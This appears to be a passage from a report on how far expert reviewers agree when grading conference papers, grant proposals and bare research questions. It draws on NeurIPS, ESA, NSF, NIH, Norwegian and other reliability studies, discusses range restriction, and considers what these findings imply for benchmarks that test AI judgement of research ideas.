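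One reason is that a very high score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose one committee scores a paper two standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.59 between committees, the other committee will on average score it about 1.2 standard deviations above. If the conference accepts 23% of papers, the cutoff is well below that, and the second committee will accept the paper about 70% of the time. If the conference accepts only 3%, the cutoff is 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the second committee will accept the same paper about 20% of the time. When it rejects the paper, one of the many good papers just below the cutoff will get lucky reviews and take its place.

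Luck in the scores explains only part of the disagreement, however. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that if NeurIPS had chosen its talks and spotlights by average score alone, about a quarter of the choices would have been made again in a rerun. The actual figure was 11%. Area chairs and programme chairs chose partly on other grounds, such as interest to a broad audience, which apparently added to the disagreement.

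In 26 of the 54 cases (48%) where one committee chose a paper for a talk or spotlight, the other committee rejected it. For ordinary accepted papers, the figure was 51%. Whether a committee chose a paper for a talk or spotlight or simply accepted it was therefore almost no guide to whether the other committee would accept it.

Hannah Bast (2018, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*) found a similar pattern at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms, where two twelve-member committees each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track. Each committee accepted 11 papers, and they agreed on seven of these, which gives a kappa of 0.54. Nine papers were "clear accepts" for one committee, meaning that every reviewer gave the top score. The other committee rejected four of them and rated only two as clear accepts.

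The committees agreed much more about the weakest papers. In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, an article for Communications of the ACM, Bast counts 20 "clear rejects" in one committee and 17 in the other. Neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. She regards her results as close to the best that a computer science conference could achieve, because the field was small and close-knit, she had matched the committees for seniority and topic, and she had pestered members for replies. With 51 papers, one changed decision would have moved the overlap by several points.

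If the same holds for research questions, a benchmark in which experts weed out poor questions will have much better labels than one in which they identify outstanding ones. But anyone testing whether an AI system can set a research agenda will be more interested in the outstanding ones.

### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. The researchers received feedback on 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right.

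The written comments show three reasons the committees disagreed. In many cases, one committee was more lenient about the same limitations. In others, the committees differed over the value of the contribution or the seriousness of its faults. Sometimes one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as close earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flawed method.

The 23.0% disagreement rate includes borderline cases. It falls to 16.0% if a doubtful acceptance counts as agreement with a rejection, and a doubtful rejection as agreement with an ordinary acceptance. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Agreement among three or four reviewers is therefore weaker evidence about a paper than it can seem, because another group might agree just as fully on the opposite verdict.

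The survey probably overstates the committees' confidence, since more diligent people may have been more likely to answer, and few people like to admit a mistake. Authors may also have affected the results. Beygelzimer and colleagues had asked them to answer both sets of reviews, but for 50 papers the authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. Only two of those papers were accepted, so this cannot account for many of the 203 split decisions.

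Lack of time or expertise cannot fully explain the disagreement. In a separate survey at the same conference, authors who had written several papers together ranked them by scientific contribution. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers contributed more, although they knew the work far better than any reviewer could.

### How much of a score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence had a second way to estimate the noise in reviews. Some reviewers are harsher than others, and to correct for this in 2014 they fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from the whole conference:

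$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Reviewer j's score for paper i again consists of the paper's quality, the reviewer's leniency and the reviewer's opinion of that paper. Since nobody scored the same paper twice, the last term includes both the reviewer's lasting opinion and their mood at the time.

The model can separate quality, leniency and opinion because each paper has several reviewers and most reviewers have several papers. The fitted variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion. Once the chairs had removed leniency, opinion accounted for 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or 49.8%, of the remaining variance. The often-repeated finding that half of a NeurIPS score is subjective comes from this calculation.

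To see whether that much subjectivity could explain the split decisions, Cortes and Lawrence simulated the conference. They gave each paper a quality and three reviewers per committee, added a subjective opinion to each review, and had each committee accept its top 23%. On average, each committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 50% in the real experiment. Cortes and Lawrence consider the two figures compatible, given the small sample, and suggest that the simulation may overestimate agreement because it leaves out the discussions that precede a decision.

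But the subjective share is probably more than half. Cortes and Lawrence support the estimate of half by saying that the model implies a correlation of 0.50 between committees, close to the observed 0.55. However, the model implies 0.50 for two individual reviewers. For the averages of three reviewers, the correlation should be 3 × 0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75. The observed value is about three standard errors below that, so the committees agreed much less than the model implies.

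Discussion between reviewers may explain the difference. If reviewers of the same paper influence one another, their scores move closer together, and a model of this kind wrongly attributes that convergence to quality. Reviewers on a second committee would also converge, but perhaps on a different verdict. Huang describes this problem in a similar analysis of another conference.

Arbuzov and colleagues chose the amount of noise in their model to reproduce the observed correlation of 0.55 between committees. In the model, quality accounts for only 29% of the variance in a review and noise for the other 71%. The model predicts that 50.5% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were rerun. This is very close to the results of both experiments, although they had not fitted the model to those results.

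With this much noise, a paper in the same simulation that truly ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance, one between the top 10% and the top 25% has a 51% chance, and one from the bottom half has a 5% chance. "Truly" again refers to the reviewers' shared judgement.

### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence did not assume that more agreement would mean better decisions. They argue that if reviewers must make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are preferable, because consistent ones would shut out the same type of paper every time.

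Seven years after the conference, they therefore compared the 2014 scores with citations, which are an imperfect measure of a paper's influence. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

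Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. This fits the pattern of agreement at both conferences, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. A conference accepts papers largely because of their scores, so accepted papers have similar scores, and this narrow range weakens any correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and the top quarter of papers get in, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would shrink to about 0.15 among the accepted ones, even if reviewers judged both equally well. The observed 0.05 is lower still, but sampling error could account for the rest. The comparison is more uncertain because Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the rejected papers, many of which may never have been published.

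Reviewers also judged, yes or no, whether the work could have a major impact, and rated their confidence in their own reviews. The impact judgement had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Confidence had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Huang called the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a decision, though Bast's small experiment is a third. More recent work relies on indirect estimates or AI reviewers.

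Huang's own estimate uses 134,912 public reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2025. A statistical model separates the papers' quality from noise in the reviews, and a simulation then assigns every paper to two committees. The committees disagree on 20% to 25% of decisions, with no clear trend over the nine years. As a check, Huang compared the 2021 simulation with that year's NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% at NeurIPS. Allowing for some randomness in the area chairs' decisions raised the simulated figure to 25.7%. The ICLR estimates may therefore be a few percentage points too low.

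Two large experiments in 2026 concerned AI assistance for reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers and papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited help from them. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%. NeurIPS announced an experiment in which reviewers work with or without a language model. Neither design compares two committees' verdicts on the same paper. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway. Such use could complicate any future duplication experiment, because reviewers on both committees who consult the same model may agree more often without judging any better.

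*APRES* (2026) reran the two-committee comparison with language models as the reviewers. The models disagreed less often than the human committees had, especially when they came from the same family. This agreement measures how alike the models are, and related models could easily miss the same flaws.

*From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports that a ranking system built on GPT models accepted 41.0% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted at ICLR 2024. The paper calls this roughly on par with the agreement between human committees, citing a figure of 48% from NeurIPS 2021. However, ICLR accepted about 31% of its papers over the years in Huang's data, compared with 23% of the duplicated papers at NeurIPS. If the system accepted as many papers as the conference did, random choice would have matched about 31% of the human acceptances, so the system was about 10 points better than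 chance. The second NeurIPS committee was about 25 points better than chance.

### From papers to research questions

All these reviewers could see the papers' results. Graders in a benchmark of bare research questions lack this shared evidence, so they should find it harder to agree. This is an inference, because none of these experiments had people grade the same work both with and without its results.

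The 2014 impact ratings offer some support. Whether a paper might have a major impact is closer than its overall quality to whether a research question is worth pursuing. The two committees' average impact ratings correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for overall quality. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because a yes-or-no rating carries less information than a score out of ten. Reducing the quality scores to two values would have lowered their correlation to about 0.41 at best. The rest may reflect real disagreement about importance, though with 166 papers it could also be chance.

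Bast's reviewers also relied heavily on evidence that a research question doesn't provide. Of 306 reviews, 263 discussed the quality of the results, 202 the write-up and 181 the evaluation. Reviewers contradicted one another about each of these on 21% to 26% of the papers, compared with over 40% if they had praised and criticized at random, so they partly agreed. In the one case where the committees clashed outright, every reviewer on one committee praised the strong results, while the other committee doubted that they meant much. If the results had been hidden, the first committee would have had no reason for its praise, but the second committee's doubts would have remained.

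On the other hand, some of the NeurIPS splits arose because only one committee had noticed a faulty proof or method, which can't happen with a bare question. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an older and more extreme example from journals. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented names and institutions. Nine articles went through review undetected, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The unknown institutions may have counted against them, but access to the full results did not guarantee a consistent verdict.

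We don't know how much these effects offset each other. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that conferences first rank papers by short summaries that give the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence for it. They had no measurement of how noisy judgements of these summaries are, so they assumed the same noise as in a full review. A research question alone contains even less information than one of these summaries. Grant review is closer to grading research questions and proposals, because panels judge a plan before anyone has carried it out.

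## Grant proposals scored by several experts

For decades, funders in many countries have sent each grant proposal to several experts, so there is evidence from well beyond computer science on how much experts agree about research plans.

### The National Science Foundation experiment

In the best-known early experiment, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) reran the review process of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most areas of science outside medicine. They took 150 proposals on which the NSF had already decided, 25 funded and 25 unfunded from each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. A second group of experts then reviewed the proposals by mail, as in the NSF's own procedure (design described in Harnad's 1985 critique of the study). *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries 2020) reports that about a quarter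 of the proposals would have had a different outcome with the other group of reviewers.

Because half of the proposals had won funding, coin tosses would have reversed half of the decisions. The actual reversal rate was about 0.25, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw". Harnad thought this interpretation was too pessimistic, and complained that their report in *Science* left out crucial details. The first NeurIPS experiment had nearly the same disagreement rate but a kappa of only 0.33, because the conference accepted a smaller share of its submissions.

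A lower success rate would also make the outcome less stable for the winners, as it did at NeurIPS. If scores followed a bell curve and the agency could fund only one proposal in ten, a second, equally consistent group of reviewers would reverse about 11% of all decisions, but 53% of the winners would lose their grants.

### Other funders

In *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications*, Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) analysed 10,023 ratings from the Australian Research Council, which funds most disciplines. They concluded that chance had played a substantial part in most of the council's decisions, and called low agreement among reviewers the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning" criticism of grant review. In *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003) had estimated the reliability of a single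 rating at 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in the sciences.

European funders have similar figures. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found that a single rating had a reliability of 0.26. Jerrim and de Vries obtained 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the largest funder of social science in the UK, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these studies, covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders.

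*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists several earlier results and adds two American data sets, one from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and one from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organizes reviews for funders. The table combines its figures with the others. The British average and the higher Australian one come from the Spearman–Brown formula.

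| Funder or review body | Proposals | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average | Reviews averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | about 4 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.44–0.53 | about 4 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| UK Economic and Social Research Council | 4,144 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
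| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 3.5–4.7 |
| US National Institutes of Health | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3 |

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.15 to 0.37, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that reviewer's at 0.39 to 0.61. For conference papers, estimates of a single reviewer's reliability ran from 0.26 to 0.34, and the estimates for most of the funders are at or below the bottom of that range. Experts may therefore agree a little less about plans than about finished work, but conferences and funders differ in too many other ways to be sure.

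A few studies report much better agreement. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, mention two. One reported a "dependent reliability" of 0.80 for individual reviewers, which is a different statistic from those in the table. In the other, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) studied a European Union scheme in which about three experts score each proposal. The experts' scores were generally close, even before they met to discuss the proposal. But Pina and colleagues measured how far each score lay from its proposal's average, which is a measure of agreement, not reliability. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals partly explains the result.

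### Who disagrees, and about what

Hesselberg and colleagues also tested possible reasons for disagreement, and published their predictions before analysing the data. Only four of their 15 predictions were correct, and four effects were the opposite of what they had predicted. Specialists chosen for a particular application disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the team had expected them to agree more. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than the others. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years. The reviewers' sex and age made very little difference.

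Leniency also had surprisingly little effect, since adjusting every reviewer's scores for habitual harshness or generosity reduced the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about particular applications. Reviewers disagreed more about some applications than others, but more than half of the variation in disagreement had no identifiable source, as we would expect if it comes from one expert's reaction to one proposal.

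Studies differ on which disciplines have the most consistent reviewers. In Austria, reviewers of humanities proposals were more reliable than reviewers in the biosciences. In Norway, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences. The two studies used different statistics. Nearly all the Norwegian evidence on disciplines also comes from one funder, so the Norwegian result may only reflect how that funder's humanities panels work.

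How reviewers are chosen can have a larger effect. The ESRC lets applicants nominate some of their own reviewers. Jerrim and de Vries found that nominees almost always gave high scores, which had almost no relation to independent reviewers' scores. Proposals with good reviews from nominees were still much more likely to be funded. A benchmark builder who asks the people behind a set of research questions to suggest graders may run into the same problem.

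### An experiment with 25 cancer proposals

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported the most extreme result in 2018. They had no access to real NIH reviews, so they imitated the agency's process in detail. They gave 43 experienced reviewers 25 real oncology applications for R01 grants, the NIH's standard awards for research projects. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, the "excellent" ones straight away and the "good" ones only after revision (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

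Most reviewers scored two applications each, for a total of 83 ratings, or about three per application. The estimated reliability of a rating was zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14), meaning that two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. The reviewers could not tell the excellent applications from the good ones. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported an alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers in an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

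Pier and colleagues also counted the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed in their written critiques. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on these either. Each reviewer's scores were consistent with the number of weaknesses they listed, but reviewers converted weaknesses into scores differently. On the NIH scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), one reviewer might list four weaknesses and give a 3, while another might list four and give a 5.

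So the reviewers disagreed both about an application's faults and about how heavily to penalize them. A shared scoring key, with a fixed penalty for each type of weakness, would leave the first kind of disagreement but might reduce the second, though perhaps not by much. In Norway, correcting for leniency hardly brought reviewers' scores closer together, which suggests that they didn't differ mainly because some always penalize faults more heavily than others. The American experiment can't settle this, because a reviewer who scored only two applications gave little evidence of how harshly they usually score.

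Hamilton reports that the researchers suggested a modified lottery, in which reviewers would reject the weaker proposals and the funder would choose at random among the rest.

### Range restriction

Some readers drew a broader conclusion than the experiment could support. Erosheva and colleagues quote an article that cites the experiment as evidence of "complete arbitrariness in the peer review process". Pier and colleagues had warned that their result might not apply to the full pool of applications. The applications in their experiment came from roughly the top 18%. Reliability is lower when applications differ little in quality, even if reviewers judge just as well, an effect called range restriction.

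Suppose that the true quality of all the proposals submitted to a funder has a variance of 1, and that a reviewer's error has a variance of 2. The reliability of a single score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2} \approx 0.33$$

Now suppose that the funder keeps only strong proposals, and that their true quality has a variance of 0.25. That is about what would remain if the funder could identify exactly the best quarter. The same reviewers, making errors of the same size, now have a reliability of

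$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 2} \approx 0.11$$

| | All proposals | Strong proposals only |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance of a reviewer's error | 2 | 2 |
| Typical gap between two reviewers' scores (standard deviation) | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability of one score | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Ceiling against one score | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Reliability of the average of three scores | 0.60 | 0.27 |

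The effect appears in real scores from two of the Norwegian funders. On a seven-point scale, the Foundation Dam's reviewers differed from an application's mean score by an average of only 0.54 points, the smallest distance of the four funders, yet their reliability was also the lowest, at 0.18. The Kavli Trust's reviewers differed by an average of 1.00 point, but their reliability was higher, at 0.26. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that the Foundation Dam's scores were bunched together, with a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 1.64 at the Kavli Trust.

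Erosheva and colleagues tested how far range restriction could lower reliability, using scores from the full range of submissions to the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Over all the applications, the reliability of one review was 0.34 and 0.37 in the two sets. They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated reliability for only the top part of the ranking. The usual estimate was zero or almost zero unless they included at least about 70% of the applications. When they started from the bottom instead, it rose above zero once they included 40% to 45%. The difference may partly be due to how reviewers used the scale. They gave the best possible score freely but hardly ever gave the worst, so the weak applications' scores were more spread out.

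A zero estimate can also be a statistical accident. Even if all proposals were equally good, their average scores would differ because of the reviewers' errors. The usual method estimates how much the averages should differ for this reason and attributes any further spread to quality. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, the spread can easily be smaller than error alone would predict. The estimated variance in quality would then be negative, so the software reports zero. Erosheva and colleagues show that this can happen even when the true variance is above zero. They also used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the variance. Its estimates for the NIH applications were similar but never exactly zero.

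However, their demonstration probably exaggerates the effect on the Wisconsin experiment, because they selected the top applications by the same scores they then tested for reliability. An application gets a very high average partly because all of its reviewers happened to like it. Keeping only such applications removes most of the differences between their averages, including some that reflected real differences in quality. In the Wisconsin experiment, the NIH had chosen the applications using other reviewers' scores, which restricts the range less.

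If quality and error follow bell curves, this milder restriction would lower reliability from 0.34 to about 0.21 when new reviewers score the top 18% of applications, chosen by the average of three earlier reviews. Reliability would fall to about 0.10 if the NIH could pick out the best 18% without error. With 83 ratings of 25 applications, a true reliability of 0.21 would produce an estimate of zero about one time in twenty, and a true reliability of 0.10 would do so about one time in five. Range restriction therefore explains a large part of the gap between 0.34 and zero, but chance or an additional cause is needed to explain the rest.

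Low agreement may also have another cause. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48 submitted to the NIH. Only half of the 48 had won funding, so their quality should have varied much more. Yet the estimated reliability for three reviewers together was 0.2, which implies only about 0.08 for one. Perhaps reviewers take less care when no grant depends on their scores. If so, benchmark graders, whose scores don't affect funding either, may be less reliable than a funder's reviewers.

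### Benchmarks built from strong proposals

Strong proposals are the easiest to collect. According to Erosheva and colleagues, US agencies have used exemptions in freedom-of-information law to withhold unsuccessful applications, so many researchers have studied only funded ones. Benchmark builders face the same obstacle, and those who extract research questions from published articles also start with work that has passed at least one review.

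A benchmark made only of such items has a low ceiling, and range restriction also weakens the correlation between each model's judgements and true quality. Suppose that, over the full range of proposals in the example above, one model's judgements correlate with true quality at 0.8 and another's at 0.5. Their correlations with a single expert's scores would be 0.46 and 0.29. If the benchmark contained only the strong proposals, each model's errors would be as large as before but the differences in quality would be smaller, so the correlations with the expert's scores would fall to 0.18 and 0.09. A builder could easily conclude that the two models were about equally bad.

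Adding weak proposals would raise all these figures, but mostly by adding easy decisions. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* treats a score better than 2.0, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), as a vote to fund. It reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores were further apart on the poorer applications, but a 3 and a 4 both mean rejection, while a 1.8 and a 2.1 split the decision.

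If a set mixes strong and weak proposals, its builders can show how well their experts distinguish the best ones by reporting reliability separately for the strong proposals. In a shorter paper, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee recommend at least labeling reliability for a restricted set "local", to avoid confusion with the "global" figure for all submissions.

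They also suggest separating the two tasks, so that reviewers first rate all the applications and then rate the strongest ones as a separate group. NIH reviewers score each application against the full range of possible submissions, so two excellent proposals may both deserve a 2, even if a reviewer forced to choose could give good reasons for preferring one. Scores from the first task therefore can't show how well reviewers would do at the second. Funders need to know this because some can fund less than a tenth of their applications and spend most of their effort choosing among good ones.

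### Disagreement as a division of labour

All of these calculations treat a reviewer's departure from the average as error. The sociologists Lowell Hargens and Jerald Herting (1990) and the philosopher Carole Lee (2012) object that editors and funding officers often choose reviewers because their expertise and opinions differ. A panel whose members disagree may then reach better decisions than one whose members think alike.

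Experts whose grades are uncorrelated can still produce an accurate average if they judge different things. Suppose the merit of a medical proposal is the average of two unrelated things, the promise of its biological idea and the quality of its statistical design. A biologist grades the idea perfectly and a statistician grades the design perfectly. Over many proposals their grades have a correlation of zero, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of zero, even though it measures merit perfectly. Two such statisticians would agree every time, but their average would correlate with merit at only 0.71. The formula fails here because it applies only to interchangeable graders, and the funder chose the biologist and the statistician for their different expertise.

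The people who first measured the disagreement at the NSF also thought some of it was legitimate. Jonathan Cole expected a great deal of disagreement about proposals at the cutting edge of research. Reviewers could differ on rational grounds, for example about the quality of an applicant's past work or the priority a subject deserves.

Comparing two panels is one way to test whether real panels work like the biologist and the statistician. If each member contributes different expertise, two panels with the same mix of specialists should agree much more closely than their individual members do. In the NSF data, averages of about four reviews had an estimated reliability of 0.48 to 0.68, assuming reviewers are interchangeable. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the proposals succeed, a second group of reviewers should then reverse 26% to 34% of decisions. The Coles estimated that 25%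 to 30% would be reversed, so there is little sign of extra agreement between groups. At NeurIPS in 2014, the committees agreed less than their members' scores implied, although they should have agreed more if members contributed different expertise. Neither comparison is decisive, because nobody made sure that both groups had the same mix of specialists for each proposal.

In the Australian data, reviewers were no more reliable on separate criteria, such as originality or methods, than on the overall score, and were sometimes less reliable, according to Erosheva and colleagues, who cite the 2003 analysis. This finding does not support another version of the argument, that experts see the same merits in a proposal but weigh them differently. If they did, they should agree fairly well on each criterion.

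The evidence on expertise is mixed. The Norwegian specialists may have disagreed more because they noticed problems that generalists overlook and then differed about how serious those problems were. But Hesselberg and colleagues note that funders may send their most complex applications to specialists, which could also explain the disagreement. In the data on poorer and top-scoring applications, reviewers' expertise made no difference to how often they agreed on funding. A division of labour also doesn't easily explain the Wisconsin finding that reviewers identified similar numbers of weaknesses but gave different scores.

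Jerrim and de Vries found that a single negative review lowered an otherwise highly rated ESRC proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%. The panel was right to listen if that reviewer was the only one with the training to spot a fatal flaw, but if the reviewer was simply hard to please, a good proposal lost its grant by bad luck. The correlation between reviewers is only 0.2, so a very low score is a poor guide to what other reviewers would think, but the correlation doesn't show which reviewer is right.

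Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but argue that a funder still has to limit it. They regard the process as unreliable if different reviewers would probably reverse a decision, whether the cause is noise, range restriction or legitimate differences of opinion. Hargens, Herting and Lee could reply that a funder with the right mix of experts does not have to choose its reviewers at random. It can send every medical proposal to one biologist and one statistician, and someone can read both reviews before deciding.

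A benchmark with a single gold label per item has no such step. If the biologist graded half of the proposals and the statistician the other half, the labels would follow two different standards. A model that judged overall merit perfectly would correlate with either expert's labels at only 0.71. Averaging the two experts' grades would solve the problem in this example if both graded every proposal and the two parts counted equally. The benchmark's builder would have to choose those weights before collecting the grades, and the gold label would be correct only for people who accepted them.

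Experts have less room to divide the work when they grade bare research questions, which have no statistical design or budget for a specialist to check. The two management scholars who disagreed about remote work both knew the field, and neither supplied expertise the other lacked, so averaging their grades would not give a more complete assessment.

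## Research questions and ideas graded before any results

Grant reviewers see a plan, a budget and often the applicant's record, while graders in a benchmark may see only a question and a reason for asking it. Two recent projects, one in management research and one in computer science, gave experts material closer to what benchmark graders see. Researchers who set priorities for health research and psychologists who study creativity have collected similar grades for much longer.

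### Management questions

Gong and colleagues had a language model turn each of 120 articles that had appeared in management journals since July 2025 into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, and told it to leave weak arguments weak. One pitch is about whether recruiters think less of job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs than of those who list volleyball. Another is about whether people who work hard for their families' sake end up with more conflict at home. The researchers say they removed the methods, but the gaming pitch still mentions a two-by-two experiment, and the family pitch a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

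Management scholars on the research team had sorted the journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Each pitch was assigned its journal's tier, and there were 30 pitches per tier. The 48 graders were editors and editorial board members of leading management journals. Each graded eight pitches as "Top", "Top−", "Good" or "Fair", so each pitch received about three grades. The median expert finished in 15 minutes, or just under two minutes per pitch.

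The experts hardly agreed on exact grades, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047. If they used the four grades equally often, two experts would give a pitch the same grade about 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kappa is unstable with so few grades per pitch, and it rises to 0.104 if the calculation uses only two grades for each. The ordinal alpha of 0.307 is roughly the reliability of a single expert. It is within the range for conference reviewers, who had whole papers to read.

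Gong and colleagues also compared the grades with the journals' tiers. Individual experts' grades matched the tier 36.2% of the time. For 89 pitches, one grade got the most votes, and it matched the tier for 37 of them (41.6%). The votes on the other 31 pitches were tied.

A second panel of 174 doctoral students, postdocs and other junior researchers did about as well as the experts. Individually they matched the tier 31.7% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 40.8% of the time. Each pitch had about 21 junior grades, compared with three from the experts, so much of the random error should have cancelled out in the junior vote. If random error had been the main obstacle, the junior majority would have done much better than the experts. The juniors as a group therefore probably saw the pitches differently from the journals, or drew the boundaries between grades in different places.

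No sign of expertise helped predict who would match the tiers. Career stage made no difference, and the correlation with accuracy was 0.06 for an expert's confidence in a grade and 0.01 for familiarity with the topic. Some experts did worse than chance and one matched every tier, but each graded only eight pitches, so luck alone would spread their results widely. The perfect score is harder to explain by luck, since there was less than a 2% chance that any of 48 typical experts would get one. That expert may have recognized some of the articles.

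However, matching four tiers exactly is a harsh test. An expert who gives the top grade to one pitch in twenty will misgrade most of the exceptional ones, even if she ranks all 120 perfectly. This effect can be large. GPT-5.2 matched the tier of only 31.0% of the pitches, but when given two pitches from different tiers, it picked the higher-tier one 78.7% of the time. It ranked pitches reasonably well but could not place the boundaries between tiers. The experts graded pitches one at a time, so nobody knows how they would have done on pairs, but 36.2% may greatly understate their ability to rank research questions.

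### What a journal's tier can show

The other objection is that journals accept articles for their methods and results as well as their questions. An article with a dull question but superb data may reach a top journal, and an expert who correctly graded the question as "Fair" would then be marked wrong. Luck also affects acceptance, as the NeurIPS experiments showed.

Gong and colleagues accept that even a perfect judge of research questions would not match every tier, but argue that comparisons between experts and models remain fair because this limit applies equally to everyone. This matters because their own models did much better than the experts. They trained four small or mid-priced models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their journals' tiers. These models matched 55.0% to 59.2% of the tiers in the benchmark, having scored close to chance before the training. Eleven leading models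 from early 2026, given a written description of the tiers, averaged 31.1%.

But the experts judged the quality of a question, whereas the trained models had practised predicting where an article would appear. Some clues to the journal have little to do with quality. *Strategic Management Journal* is in the exceptional tier, and none of the lower tiers has a journal devoted to strategy, so a pitch about corporate strategy is more likely to be in the exceptional tier, whatever its merits. Similarly, a pitch about leadership may point to the fair tier, which includes *Leadership Quarterly*. *Academy of Management Review*, another exceptional journal, publishes theory, so a lack of data in a pitch is also a clue.

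The researchers argue against this explanation. Untrained models presumably know the journal rankings already, so they should have done better than chance if such clues were enough. But a model asked about quality has little reason to look for clues to the journal. When the researchers named journal lists in the instructions, leading models began matching pitches to journals by topic and style, but they still did worse than the trained models.

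A test with shorter pitches is also hard to interpret. With only 40 to 60 words and most of the theory and methods gone, the largest trained model, GPT-4.1, still matched 49.2% of the tiers, while the smallest GPT model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1 therefore probably did not depend mainly on study designs, but the short pitches still revealed their topics.

The trained models' results therefore show that a pitch contains more information about its journal than the experts used, but not that the models are better judges of research questions. A fairer test would pay experts to predict the journal, or would compare the experts' and models' judgments with what later happened to questions that had equally good methods. The experts' agreement with one another is low whether or not the tiers are a good measure of quality.

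### Ideas for language-model research

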